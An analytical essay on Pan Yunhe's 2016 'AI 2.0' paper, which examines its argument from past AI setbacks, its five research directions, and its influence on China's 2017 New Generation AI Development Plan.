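# Pan Yunhe's "AI 2.0": the 2016 paper and its place in Chinese AI policy

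## The 2016 paper and its argument from three failures

"Artificial Intelligence 2.0", or AI 2.0, is the Chinese computer scientist Pan Yunhe's name for a new generation of artificial intelligence that he believed was taking shape by the mid-2010s. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2016) argued that the internet, sensor networks, large datasets and new social demands had changed the conditions in which AI develops, that AI's aims were changing with them, and that China should pursue five directions of research in response. Much of the interest in this short paper comes from its connection with the national plan for "new-generation" AI that the Chinese government issued in July 2017.

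Pan trained as an architect at Tongji University in Shanghai, then took a master's degree in computer science at Zhejiang University in 1981. He was president of Zhejiang University from 1995 to 2006 and executive vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE), the national academy that advises the government on engineering, from 2006 to 2014, according to the University of Macau's *Speaker Profile*. His research was in computer graphics, computer art and computer-aided design. The Computer History Museum's *Yunhe Pan* credits him with the concept of AI 2.0 and with "cross-media intelligence", which became one of the five directions. China Vitae, a database of Chinese officials, lists him as an alternate member of the Communist Party's Central Committee from 2007 to 2012.

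The paper takes up five pages of the December 2016 issue of *Engineering* and contains no experiment, new data or formal model. Pan surveys the history of AI, describes its present state, defines a new stage and ends with recommendations to his own country. The CAE launched the journal in 2015, according to the journal's *Aims & scope*, and the home page presents it as the academy's flagship, under the academy's supervision. Pan had stepped down as the academy's executive vice-president two years before the paper appeared, so he was making his proposal in the journal of an institution he had helped to run. The paper is best read as a programme, and like other writing of that kind, it is broad and confident but offers little proof.

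Pan wrote during an AI boom. He notes that large technology companies had bought about 140 AI firms since 2011, and that in March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Earlier booms had ended badly, however. Pan identifies three setbacks in sixty years and looks for what they had in common.

### Three setbacks

His first case comes from Britain. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded university science there, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no background in the field, for an outside opinion. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the research into three categories by its long-term motive. Category A, "advanced automation", aimed to replace people with machines for particular tasks such as reading print, translating or assembling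 products. Category C used computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, "building robots", was meant to bridge the two. It covered any device or program that mimicked human abilities without doing a useful job, such as stacking coloured blocks, playing chess or solving puzzles. Lighthill found respectable if disappointing progress in A and C. He thought B was failing, and without that bridge he doubted that AI was a single field.

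Pan reports Lighthill's ranking correctly but makes his verdict harsher. According to Pan, Lighthill found that robot research had no value and should be cancelled. The published report does not recommend cancelling it. Lighthill says he offers no detailed, costed proposals, and the council had also removed his comments on particular British projects before printing. He predicts that category B will lose prestige and then money, while some of its robots will be absorbed into A or C. British AI research did slow sharply afterwards, and historians have long considered the report a major cause.

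Pan concludes from this only that AI "was still in its infancy" in 1973. Unfortunately, he does not discuss Lighthill's explanation for why the research had stalled, which was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that reasons over a store of facts has to consider ways of combining them, and the number of combinations grows far faster than the store. Twenty facts make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, while a thousand facts make about half a million pairs and 166 million triples. Faster computers do little to overcome such growth. Lighthill observed that the programs that worked were those whose developers had built in a great deal of detailed human knowledge about one narrow problem. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from mass-spectrometer readings.

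Science policy also played a large part in the affair. Drawing on Lighthill's private papers, the historian Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the research council gave Lighthill a steer before he began his supposedly independent report, and that he spent thirty-nine working days on it. Agar traces the report's criticisms to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Specialists disagreed about the report. The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham basically agreed with it, while Donald Michie, who led much of the work at Edinburgh, complained for years that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) leaves open how far the steer influenced him. Either way, the setback owed something to a funding body's doubts and one man's philosophy of research, which are separate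 from the state of the technology.

The second case is Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project, which the Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran from 1982 to 1992. The ministry wanted a machine that could draw inferences from stored knowledge, whereas ordinary computers processed data. Pan describes the target as a parallel machine with 1,000 processing units that could hold a billion items of information and eventually listen and speak. He writes that the project spent $850 million without a breakthrough on the key technical problems.

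That cost is about double what other accounts give. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* also gives about ¥54 billion over eleven years. Exchange rates don't explain the difference. Ishikawa's conversion uses a rate of about 130 yen to the dollar, while Pan's total would need a rate of about 64, far stronger than the yen ever was during the project. Popular histories of AI often give $850 million as the ministry's initial budget, so Pan may have mistaken planned spending for actual spending.

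"No breakthroughs" is also a little harsh. The project's engineers built five models of parallel inference machine, the largest with 512 processors, and the IPSJ Computer Museum describes the system as the fastest and largest of its kind in the world. But almost nobody bought that kind of computer. Ordinary commercial processors improved so quickly that general-purpose workstations were soon faster than specialised ones, and the applications mostly remained demonstrations.

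Pan concludes that innovation and software should lead AI development, with hardware in support. This fits the fate of the machines better than the plan behind them, which started from a theory of software. According to Waseda University's *Aim of the Project*, the researchers took logical inference over knowledge bases to be the core function of future computing and chose logic programming as the language for the whole system. A logic program is a set of logical statements, and running it means proving something from them. The researchers committed early to this one kind of software and then built hardware to suit it. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, an assessment in the project's archive, instead faults a framework better suited to industrial development than to basic research, and lists duration, phases, milestones and hardware among the things managers had fixed in advance. The organisers,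 however, recalled in Waseda University's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* that they were to plan each of three stages in detail only at the end of the one before, and to set the budget by results. The two accounts are compatible if the managers could revise the steps but not the goal, which seems the most likely reading.

Cyc, Pan's third case, was an attempt to write down common sense. Its staff entered by hand, in a formal language, the everyday facts that people rely on without stating them, so that a computer could reason with them as a person would. Pan correctly dates the project to 1984 but wrongly places it at Stanford University. Douglas Lenat, who had been on the faculty at Stanford, started Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Austin, Texas, a research consortium that American computer companies had formed largely in answer to Japan's fifth-generation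 project, Pan's second case. Because the same enthusiasm for machines that reason over stored knowledge produced both projects in the same few years, their setbacks are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

Pan writes that Cyc declined from the end of the 1990s, when search engines gave people a more powerful way to find knowledge, and that linking Cyc to outside databases could not save it. He calls the decline "beyond retrieval", which goes too far, because a company, Cycorp, was still developing Cyc when he wrote. He concludes that nobody can supply knowledge on Cyc's scale by asking human experts, and that machines should acquire it automatically from their environment.

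### One cause for three failures

Pan concludes that these failures were "consistently caused by AI incompatibility with variations in the information environment", and the rest of the paper depends on this inference. He uses "information environment" to mean the data, networks, devices and connected people that AI can draw on at a given time. He adds that AI is driven by research and by the information environment with its accompanying social goals, and that the second of these "always has the stronger driving force".

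Pan's inference works well for Cyc. A small staff was typing in facts while millions of people began putting text online, and the world changed faster than the project could. Even here the fit is looser than Pan suggests, because a search engine finds pages, while Cyc was meant to draw conclusions from facts so obvious that hardly anyone writes them down, which is why its staff entered them by hand. The web made Cyc look slow and expensive well before anyone had shown that a machine could learn common sense from online text.

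The other two cases support Pan's argument much less. His remark about Lighthill concerns the youth of the field, and his remark about Japan concerns the order of software and hardware. He doesn't mention the information environment in either remark or explain how they relate to it. His list of what the new environment contains includes the internet, mobile devices, networked communities, sensor networks and big data, but not processors, so arguing that cheap commercial processors changed the Japanese project's environment would go beyond his own account. And if "incompatibility with the environment" includes both a lack of data at the start and the later arrival of a better product, it seems to cover almost any failed technology.

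Pan's three cases support a better argument than the one he makes. In each, people needed to put a great deal of knowledge into a machine and had no practical way to do it. Lighthill saw that programs worked only when programmers had packed them with human knowledge of one narrow field. The Japanese engineers built machines to reason over large knowledge bases, which somebody would have had to fill, and Lenat's team tried to fill one. On this reading, the bottleneck was the supply of knowledge, which the internet and cheap sensors did increase. Machine translation, which Pan leaves out of his setbacks, would have been a stronger example than any of his three. A 1966 review by the US National Academy of Sciences found that enormous sums had bought very little, and Lighthill later called machine translation the most notorious disappointment in the field. It began to work well decades later,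 when researchers could train programs on large collections of translated text.

Even the improved version does not show that the information environment is a stronger force than research. Lighthill's combinatorial explosion gets worse as a knowledge base grows, so a richer information environment would have made things harder for the programs of 1972. Researchers had to find methods that benefit from more data before more data could help. AlphaGo, Pan's leading example of recent success, learned in part by playing against itself, so it generated much of its own data, and it owed a great deal to a clever combination of neural networks and search. Three failures could show at most that a poor environment can make a project fail. To show that environment "always" outweighs research, Pan would also have to compare successes and find a way to separate the two contributions.

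Pan's choice of cases also deserves some suspicion. The historian Garvey (2018) warns in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that most accounts of AI's booms and "winters" come from people inside the field, usually from an American point of view. Pan is also an insider, though not an American one, and he relies on a popular history from 1993 for the founding of AI. His errors about where Cyc was based and the Japanese budget do little damage to his reasoning, but they suggest that he used familiar stories as illustrations without checking them.

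### Four outside changes and a definition

If the environment drives AI, a new environment should bring a new kind of AI. Pan lists four changes that he thinks are bringing one about.

Pan begins with the information environment. Mobile phones, sensor networks, connected vehicles and wearable devices had spread through cities and linked individuals and groups across the world. In his account, the world used to consist of two spaces, the physical world and human society, and cyberspace has become a third. He calls the result a ternary space, or CPH for cyber, physics and human society. People already acted on the physical world, but now sensors also carry information about it into cyberspace, and networks connect cyberspace with people. Pan expects new forms of computing where the spaces interact, including augmented reality, which lays digital images over a view of real surroundings, and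 "man-in-the-loop" systems, in which a person takes part in the machine's working cycle.

The next change is in social demand. Pan says academic curiosity used to drive AI research, but demand now came from cities, hospitals, transport, logistics, factories and the makers of phones and driverless cars, which is why so many companies had taken it up. The goals of AI were changing too. Researchers had pursued "using a computer to simulate human intelligence", but were turning to systems that combine machines and people, systems that organise crowds of people and machines over a network, and still larger systems such as an "intelligent city", which joins people, physical infrastructure and computing. The last change is in data resources. AI had come to rely on data-driven algorithms, and the data now came from sensors, images, sound and video as well as text. Pan thinks this will challenge the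 Turing test, the traditional yardstick of machine intelligence, because the test uses only written symbols.

In the list, the information environment and data resources overlap almost completely, as do social demand and goals. That leaves two changes, one in what AI has to work with and one in what people want from it. Pan's definition, which he calls preliminary, has the same two parts. It describes AI 2.0 as a generation of AI based on a changed information environment and a changed set of goals. These goals are practical, ranging from intelligent cities and digital economies to smart homes and vehicles.

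This is circular, because Pan presents the change in AI's goals as one of the outside forces that bring about AI 2.0 and then includes new goals in its definition. A change in what AI researchers aim at happens inside the field. It could be a result of the new environment, or a decision that Pan is urging his colleagues to take, but it can hardly also be an external cause. The definition also gives no test for classifying systems, so nobody could use it to settle whether a particular program from 2016 belonged to AI 1.0 or AI 2.0. The term works tolerably well as a name for a period and a programme.

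### The break with earlier AI

Pan says that AI 2.0 is a new stage, different from the previous sixty years of AI. The difference he states most plainly is the turn away from simulating human intelligence and toward hybrid, crowd and city-scale systems.

Pan can point to hardly any break in method between AI 2.0 and earlier AI. He regards deep learning, the technique behind most of the successes he mentions, as very important but hard to explain and to generalise. He hopes future machine learning will combine data with explicit knowledge and be more general and easier to explain, but he offers no algorithm or result that would achieve this.

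Lighthill's report weakens the case that AI 2.0 marked a break in purpose. In 1972 his category A already consisted entirely of practical automation, such as reading handwriting, recognising speech, translating, and designing and assembling products. One of its longer-term aims was to combine a knowledge base with problem-solving programs to improve industrial and economic planning, much as Pan hopes AI 2.0 will help people manage cities, economies and financial risk. Cooperation between people and machines was not new either. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had proposed "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960, and Lighthill describes mathematicians who proved most of a theorem themselves and left the remaining cases to a computer. Category B covered the simulation of human abilities for its own sake, and Lighthill's advice was in effect to let it decline and tie everything else more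 closely to its field of application. Lighthill, whose report was the first of Pan's three setbacks, thus wanted much the same change of direction that Pan wanted in 2016, though Pan does not remark on this. Pan doesn't abandon the older aim altogether, since he still calls the simulation of human intelligence important.

Pan's remaining argument, about changed conditions, is well founded. In 1972 a large computer could barely manage a slow conversation about blocks on an imaginary table. Nobody could have organised a hundred thousand volunteers over a network, or read a whole city's traffic from sensors, because the network and the sensors did not exist. The crowd and city-scale systems on Pan's list are new purposes mainly because new conditions had made them possible, while hybrid systems are an old purpose pursued with better equipment.

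An argument from conditions also suits China. If environment and demand drive AI more strongly than research does, China already had an advantage in 2016 because it had many connected people, factories and growing cities. Otherwise, it would have had to catch up with the laboratories that had produced deep learning and AlphaGo. Pan's evidence for China is almost all about environment and demand. He cites more than 330 cities building "intelligent city" projects, a search-engine market of around 60 billion yuan in 2014, and sales of 56,000 industrial robots in the same year, up 54 per cent. He gives no comparable figures for the quality of Chinese AI research.

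## The five research directions and the examples behind them

Pan drew five research directions from his argument about changed conditions. He described each one twice, first as an emerging technology and then, more briefly, as a recommendation to China. In January 2017 *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering*, a journal that Zhejiang University publishes with Springer, ran a special issue on AI 2.0 with surveys of four of the directions. A survey of the fifth, human-machine systems, followed in the next issue. Pan introduced the special issue and co-wrote its survey of big data, so these articles elaborate his programme rather than test it independently.

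### Big-data-based intelligence

Hospitals, factories and cities collect far more data than anyone can read. Pan wants research on how to turn this data into usable knowledge and then into intelligent behaviour. His leading example is AlphaGo.

A typical position in Go offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. DeepMind's engineers narrowed the search with two neural networks. The "policy network" gives each legal move a probability, which the program uses to decide where to look first. The "value network" estimates the chance of winning from a given position, so the program does not have to play every line to the end.

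Monte Carlo tree search combines the two. The program follows one line of play after another from the current position, and at each step it picks the move with the largest Q + u. Q is the average result so far of the lines that include that move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. The bonus steers the search toward promising moves that it has hardly tried, and shrinks as visits accumulate. The program evaluates the position at the end of each line, using the value network and a quick simulated game, and updates the averages for the moves in that line. When the search ends, it plays the move it has visited most.

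Only part of AlphaGo's training fits the label of big data. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games that strong amateurs had played on an internet server, which matches Pan's description well. But there were too few human games to train the value network. Successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share a single outcome, so the network memorised results and evaluated new positions badly. The researchers instead had the program play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each.

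In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It started from the rules and random moves, and played only against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It still learned from an enormous amount of data, but computers generated all of it from the rules of Go rather than collecting it from sensors, phones or the web. Pan could not have known this in 2016, although he does mention self-play. The result matters for the uses he names, intelligent medicine, the intelligent economy and intelligent cities. A program can practise Go against itself because the rules determine exactly what follows each move, but nobody has such rules for a patient or a city.

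Pan's other example, the cooling of Google's data centres, illustrates this direction much better, though he garbles the figures. DeepMind trained neural networks on past sensor readings, such as temperatures and pump speeds, to predict how efficiently a site would run under different settings. Pan writes that the software improved power efficiency by 15 per cent and saved "hundreds of billions of dollars", while the title of the news article he cites gives a 40 per cent cut in power use. According to DeepMind's announcement of July 2016, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent, which lowered a site's overhead, meaning all energy not used for computing, by 15 per cent. Google's sites then averaged about 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, so the saving would be roughly 1.6 per cent of a typical site's electricity.

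The dollar figure cannot be right. Google used about 4.4 million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2014. Even at a high price of $100 per megawatt-hour, that would cost $440 million, and 1.6 per cent of that is about $7 million a year. Pan may have meant hundreds of millions, which would still be optimistic. His practical point still holds. He says China's data centres together consumed as much energy as the Three Gorges power station generates, and even one or two per cent of that is worth saving.

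Pan asks for "knowledge computing", meaning software that mines knowledge from many kinds of data and keeps learning as the data change. *Challenges and opportunities*, a 2017 survey he co-wrote with Zhuang, Wu and Chen, proposes combining machine learning with human knowledge, including explicit logical rules, to make AI more general, robust and explainable. A 2016 method cited in the survey shows how this can work. Its inventors trained a neural network to judge whether film reviews were favourable, using the rule that in a sentence of the form "A but B", the second part carries the overall opinion. During training they repeatedly adjusted the network's answers just enough to respect the rule, then trained the network to match both the adjusted answers and the correct labels. People still have to supply rules, as Cyc's staff did, but a single rule can be useful because the network learns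 everything else from examples.

### Internet crowd intelligence

Some problems are too big for any one team and too hard for software alone. Pan's main example is EyeWire, an online game from Sebastian Seung's laboratory at Princeton University, in which volunteers map the neurons of the retina. An electron microscope photographs the tissue in very thin slices, and someone must follow each neuron's branches from slice to slice. Software colours in the parts it recognises, and a player working on a small cube of tissue adds pieces it has missed. The system compares the work of several players before accepting it. Pan reports that 165,000 people from 145 countries took part. Their maps helped Seung's group propose in 2014 how a mouse's retina detects the direction of motion.

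Comparing several players' answers improves accuracy when their mistakes are independent. If five such players each judge a piece correctly 80 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 94 per cent of the time. Extra players add little if a misleading image leads them all to make the same mistake. Much of the work of designing a crowd system is therefore keeping errors independent and finding out whose judgement to trust.

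Pan classifies crowd work by difficulty, following a 2016 article in *Science* by Pietro Michelucci and Janis Dickinson. In ordinary crowdsourcing, an organiser splits a job into small separate tasks and combines the answers. In a complex workflow, one person's output becomes another's input, as when some people draft a text and others correct it. In a problem-solving ecosystem, participants work together on an open-ended problem and build on one another's ideas over time. EyeWire is fairly simple and mostly belongs with ordinary crowdsourcing, while Wikipedia, another of Pan's examples, is closer to an ecosystem.

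Pan also lists the Chinese question-and-answer sites Baidu Q&A and Zhihu. These are less clearly artificial intelligence, since people write the answers and the site stores and ranks them. Pan argues that people and the network together form a new type of intelligent system, but a good library might also fit that description. The case is stronger where machines learn from the crowd, as in a paper in the 2017 special issue that uses crowd labels to train a deep network to tell apart people or places that share a name.

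Pan considers research on crowd intelligence preliminary, and calls for theory, management methods and platforms that can keep a crowd orderly and safe while it learns. He names two broad uses, scientific research and economic development. Li, Wu and colleagues (2017) go further in *Crowd intelligence in AI 2.0 era*, ranking crowd intelligence among the most prominent features of AI 2.0 research.

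### Cross-media intelligence

A person who hears barking and sees a dog connects the two without effort. This is difficult for computers because they store an image as a grid of pixels, a sound as a wave and a text as a string of symbols, which can't be compared directly. Peng, Huang and Zhao (2017), in *An Overview of Cross-media Retrieval*, call this the "media gap". In their example, a user submits an image to find matching audio clips. A common solution is to train one network for each medium, so that every item becomes a list of numbers of the same length and matching items get similar lists. The computer can then find the clips whose lists are closest to that of the image.

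Pan credits "Chinese scientists" with the concept of cross-media computing, citing a 2008 paper he co-authored. He and his colleagues assumed that pictures, sounds and text in the same document share a meaning. A document containing both a photograph and a recording therefore links the two, and the program can follow such links to find sounds similar in meaning to a picture. The term may well be theirs, but researchers were already working on the problem in the 1980s, when they combined sound with images of the speaker's lips to recognise speech. Most people outside China call this kind of work "multimodal".

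The rest of Pan's evidence is uneven. He attributes a discussion of "cross-media" to a 2013 *Nature* article, but his reference list dates it to 2010, and the article is a collection of scientists' forecasts for 2020. He also cites a 2014 *Science* article about Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu cases from web searches and at one point predicted more than double the official share of doctor's visits for flu-like illness. In it, David Lazer and his co-authors recommended combining search data with official health statistics. This is good advice about big data, but it has little to do with joining pictures to words, because both kinds of data are series of numbers. Another of Pan's examples, Pokémon Go, lays cartoon creatures over a phone's camera picture, which did not require recognizing what was in the scene.

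His best example is software that writes descriptions of videos. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2017) outline a similar technique for still images in *Current trends in the development of intelligent unmanned autonomous systems*. A convolutional network, which detects local patterns and builds them into larger ones, reduces the picture to a set of features. A recurrent network, which handles sequences, then turns the features into a sentence one word at a time. The program has to connect what is in the picture with what the words mean, which is the ability Pan is after. He wants machines that can "see and hear better", draw analogies between media and learn by themselves, for use in security, design and the creative industries.

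### Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence

Pan thought that machines might surpass people in specialised fields but were unlikely to do so in general intelligence within sixty years. In the meantime, he wanted people and computers to work together and achieve more than either could alone, which he wrote as "1 + 1 > 2". His examples were wearable devices, intelligent vehicles, exoskeletons and surgery in which a surgeon works with a robot. Some of these involve less intelligence than others; an exoskeleton, for example, mainly adds strength. Pan did not propose a way to measure the gain. The natural test would compare the pair with whichever partner does better alone. A pair can fail this test if, for example, a doctor overrules a program that was right.

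Zheng, Liu and Ren (2017), in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*, divide the field into two models. In the "human-in-the-loop" model, a person might check doubtful cases or choose among options. In the other, engineers design the learning system to imitate aspects of human thinking, such as intuitive reasoning or knowledge of cause and effect. A driverless car of this kind might slow down when a ball rolls into the road because its causal model includes children chasing balls.

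It is odd to call such a car a hybrid of human and machine, because nobody needs to be present when it makes its decision. The label also fits poorly with Pan's paper, which contrasts hybrid systems with the simulation of human intelligence. Building human-like reasoning into a machine is a form of simulation, so Zheng and colleagues are using "hybrid" to describe the older goal of AI that Pan contrasts with hybrid systems.

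The human-in-the-loop model dates back at least to *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), in which Licklider proposed that people should set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work that prepares the way for a decision. When he recorded his own working time, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding data or plotting graphs. Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary because machines might eventually do most thinking alone. He guessed that it might remain useful for anywhere from 10 to 500 years, a range that includes Pan's sixty years. On Licklider's view, research on hybrid systems would eventually stop being useful, but Zheng and colleagues hold that machines can never completely replace people, however intelligent the machines become, because human problems are uncertain and open-ended.

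China had its own precursor. In 1990 Qian Xuesen, who had led the country's missile programme, published a method called "metasynthesis" with Yu Jingyuan and Dai Ruwei. It was meant for studying systems too complicated for any single theory, such as a national economy. Experts from several fields first offer qualitative judgements, which modellers turn into equations and fit to statistics. A computer then simulates the effects of different policies, and the experts examine the results and revise the model until they are satisfied. Qian's collaborators had used this approach to study food subsidies, prices and wages in the 1980s. He later proposed a permanent "workshop" to bring together experts, data and computers. Pan similarly hoped that AI 2.0 would help people manage economies and cities. Metasynthesis belongs to crowd intelligence as much as to hybrid intelligence because it organises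 a group of experts.

Neither Pan nor Zheng and colleagues cite Licklider or Qian. But the special issue includes a short paper with a design for collective intelligence based on Qian's workshop, so at least some contributors saw the connection.

### Autonomous-intelligent systems

Pan observes that robot builders have long imitated living bodies and most of their machines failed in use. He mentions a four-legged "mechanical mule" that the US military tried before returning to unmanned combat vehicles. Unmanned aircraft and cars had meanwhile developed quickly. Pan concludes that automating machinery is easier, cheaper and more effective than copying animals, and he thinks this is especially important for Chinese manufacturing. He calls for research on technology, architecture, platforms and design standards, with uses from driverless vehicles to intelligent factories.

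Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence for Pan's conclusion, though they do not share it. They report that about 8,000 unmanned ground vehicles served in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and had carried out 125,000 tasks there by September 2010. At sea, engineers have built robotic fish, crabs, snakes and turtles, but most were not good enough for practical work. Underwater gliders, which move by changing their buoyancy, have gone on many ocean surveys. Zhang and colleagues still expect better materials, power sources and sensors to make the animal-like machines useful, and they consider soft robots that imitate muscle or an elephant's trunk a promising field.

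Pan's argument also confuses a machine's shape with its autonomy. Wheels are efficient on roads, but the mule's designers wanted it to carry loads over ground where wheeled vehicles get stuck. Whether a robot has legs or wheels doesn't determine whether it can act by itself or needs a human driver. Soldiers steered most of the ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan by remote control, so the robots' success is useful evidence about wheels and tracks but very little evidence about autonomous intelligence.

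Zhang and colleagues describe autonomy more carefully, using drones. Under remote control, a person flies the aircraft. Under automatic control, the drone holds its height, speed and course by following a prewritten program, and most drones had reached this stage by 2016. An autonomous drone would change its own route when it met an obstacle or when its mission changed. The human role shrinks at each stage, from operating the drone ("in the loop") to only monitoring it ("on the loop") to assigning a task and leaving the drone to carry it out ("off the loop"). Zhang and colleagues regard the last as the goal.

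### How the five overlap

A city traffic system would need all five directions. Suppose a lorry overturns at a busy junction in the evening. Cameras show stationary cars, and passers-by send in messages and recordings, which cross-media software would have to recognise as reports of the same event. The city also uses crowd intelligence, because drivers' phones supply their speeds and some drivers report which lanes are blocked. Big-data-based intelligence, in the form of a model trained on months of past traffic, forecasts how far the queue will spread in the next half hour. Autonomous controllers retime the signals, and driverless buses change their routes. The system is a hybrid of human and machine intelligence because an operator uses the forecast to decide whether to close a road for the ambulances.

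The five directions are different kinds of thing. Big-data-based intelligence is closest to a method, though one so general that the other four all use it. Cross-media intelligence is named after a type of data. Crowd and hybrid intelligence are ways of dividing work between people and machines, and differ mainly in how many people take part. Autonomous-intelligent systems are a class of products. Pan's lists of uses also overlap, with robotics and "aided education" appearing under both hybrid intelligence and autonomous systems. EyeWire could go under three headings, since it combines a crowd, a learning program and close cooperation between the two.

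Overlap does little harm in a list of promising subjects, but it makes projects hard to classify and progress in each direction hard to measure. Hybrid and autonomous systems can also conflict. In the traffic example, somebody has to decide whether the signals should change at once or wait for the operator's approval. Zheng and colleagues would keep the operator involved because no machine can foresee every situation, whereas Zhang and colleagues want machines reliable enough to run unsupervised. Pan recommends both and does not say how to choose between them.

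## From academy proposal to national programme

Pan's paper came out of a larger CAE study he led, "Strategic Research on Artificial Intelligence 2.0 in China", whose purpose was to advise the government. The study and the paper share a name and a list of five directions, and Pan was behind both, so it is easy to credit the paper with the study's effects.

### The study came first

By July 2016 China's central authorities had approved drafting a national AI plan. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, writes in *China's AI Agenda Advances* in The Diplomat that the drafting built on research Pan had already led at the academy. The Ministry of Science and Technology commissioned the academy to draw up a medium- and long-term strategy for China to lead in AI by 2030.

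On 1 September 2016 the academy held the founding meeting of an expert committee for this work. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), a short notice about one of the members, lists the topics the committee planned to cover: big data, group intelligence, cross-media perception and reasoning, hybrid intelligence, unmanned systems and new applications. The first five are the directions Pan published three months later. The committee had also begun to form groups on these topics, and the Fudan dean joined the one on big data.

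The paper appeared in December, at least five months after the government had decided to have a plan, so it cannot have caused that decision. It also did not introduce the drafters to the five directions, since they already had access to Pan and his study. It did explain the programme's reasoning in English, in a journal anyone could read, and it might have helped win over officials or scientists in the seven months before the Plan came out.

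### A sixteenth megaproject

In Chinese science policy, a megaproject is a large research programme with its own central funding. In the summer of 2016 the government chose fifteen for its "Science and Technology Innovation 2030" list. These included projects on big data and on intelligent manufacturing and robotics, but none specifically on AI. The academy proposed adding "AI 2.0", and the science ministry accepted the proposal in the first half of 2017.

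Accounts differ on the month. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, dates the addition to February 2017, while Kania writes that the ministry announced its decision in May. On 11 March, the science minister Wan Gang told reporters that China would launch "all 15" of its major projects that year, as Zhang (2017) reported in *Major science innovation projects set for this year*.

The decision, or at least the first official word of it, seems to date from February. Kania's earlier RealClearDefense article, *Swarms at War*, cites a science ministry item of 16 February as its source for China's new AI roadmap. Wan may have been speaking of the original list, whose planning had begun in 2016, and the ministry may have waited until May to present the sixteenth project as settled. On either date, AI 2.0 was on the list before the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its plan.

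By the end of June, Wan had announced that the government would soon release a strategy running to 2030, with a series of core research projects and more money for training specialists (Ma and Zhang, 2017, *China intending to take lead with national AI plan*).

### What the 2017 Plan took from Pan

The State Council (2017) published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, dated 8 July, on 20 July. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the world's most advanced AI by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, when its core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

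The Plan's opening paragraph is very close to Pan's argument. It also states that AI had entered a new stage after sixty years, and gives similar reasons.

| | Pan's paper, December 2016 | Opening of the 2017 Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Internet, mobile devices, online communities | Mobile internet |
| Data and sensors | Big data, sensor networks | Big data, sensor networks |
| Demand | New needs of cities, industry and medicine | Strong economic and social demand |
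| Computing power | Not among the drivers | Supercomputing |
| Brain science | Not among the drivers | Brain science |
| Five directions | All five | All five, slightly reworded |
| Brain-inspired intelligence | Not among the directions | Ready to take off |
| Chips | Not among the directions | A growing trend, with hardware and platforms |

Adding supercomputing corrects a weakness in Pan's account, which had left processors out of the information environment. The Plan's drafters may have added brain science for administrative as well as scientific reasons. The megaproject list already included a brain project, and the drafters wanted the new AI project and the older ones to support each other.

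The similarities go well beyond the opening. The Plan lists eight areas of basic theory. The first five are Pan's directions, and the other three are advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing for AI. Of its eight key technologies, the first five correspond to the same directions, and the rest are virtual reality, chips and natural language processing. Some of the phrasing also matches. Pan and the Plan both call for methods combining "data-driven" and "knowledge-guided" AI, and for machine learning with high explainability and strong generalisation. The Plan also calls for research on the "ternary" coordination of people, machines and things, which closely resembles Pan's ternary space.

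The two texts came from overlapping groups of people working on the same commission, so their resemblance mainly confirms that Pan's study fed into the Plan. It would be good evidence of influence if the texts had separate origins.

The five directions also occupy a limited part of the Plan, organising the chapter on research and the description of the new megaproject. The drafters called the research programmes collectively "1+N", where "1" is the megaproject and "N" is the AI work in existing state programmes. Most of the remaining chapters cover other subjects, including AI in farming, banking, courts and policing, the sharing of technology between civilian and military research, computing infrastructure, new university departments, and laws and ethical rules. All five directions appear in the research goals for 2020, but only three of them, autonomous, hybrid and crowd intelligence, appear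 in the goals for 2030, alongside brain-inspired intelligence.

The Plan's drafters found China's "unique advantage" in the combination of growing technical ability, huge amounts of data, huge demand and an open market, which is largely Pan's argument from environment and demand. But they were more candid than the paper about China's weaknesses, admitting that the country lacked major original results and was well behind in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The need for a national plan to close these gaps suggests that research mattered more than Pan implied.

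### How AI 2.0 became "new-generation AI"

The term "AI 2.0" does not appear in the Plan. The official phrase is 新一代人工智能, "new-generation artificial intelligence", and the megaproject took that name too. Only the label changed, since Pan had already defined AI 2.0 as a "new generation of AI" and had written of "the next-generation AI, namely AI 2.0" in his early 2017 editorial, *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*. English translations have used both "next" and "new". Creemers, Webster and colleagues first called the document the "Next Generation" plan in *Full Translation* (2017) and changed this to "New Generation" in 2018.

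We can only guess why officials preferred the longer name, but the most likely reason is that it sounded like other Chinese policy. The government had been promoting "new-generation information technology" as a strategic industry since 2010, and a similar phrase would be easy to fit into later documents. A version number might also have looked like the brand of one academy's project. The official name spread quickly. In December 2017 the industry ministry issued a three-year plan for the "new-generation" AI industry, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) presents as one of several documents that added detail to the State Council's outline.

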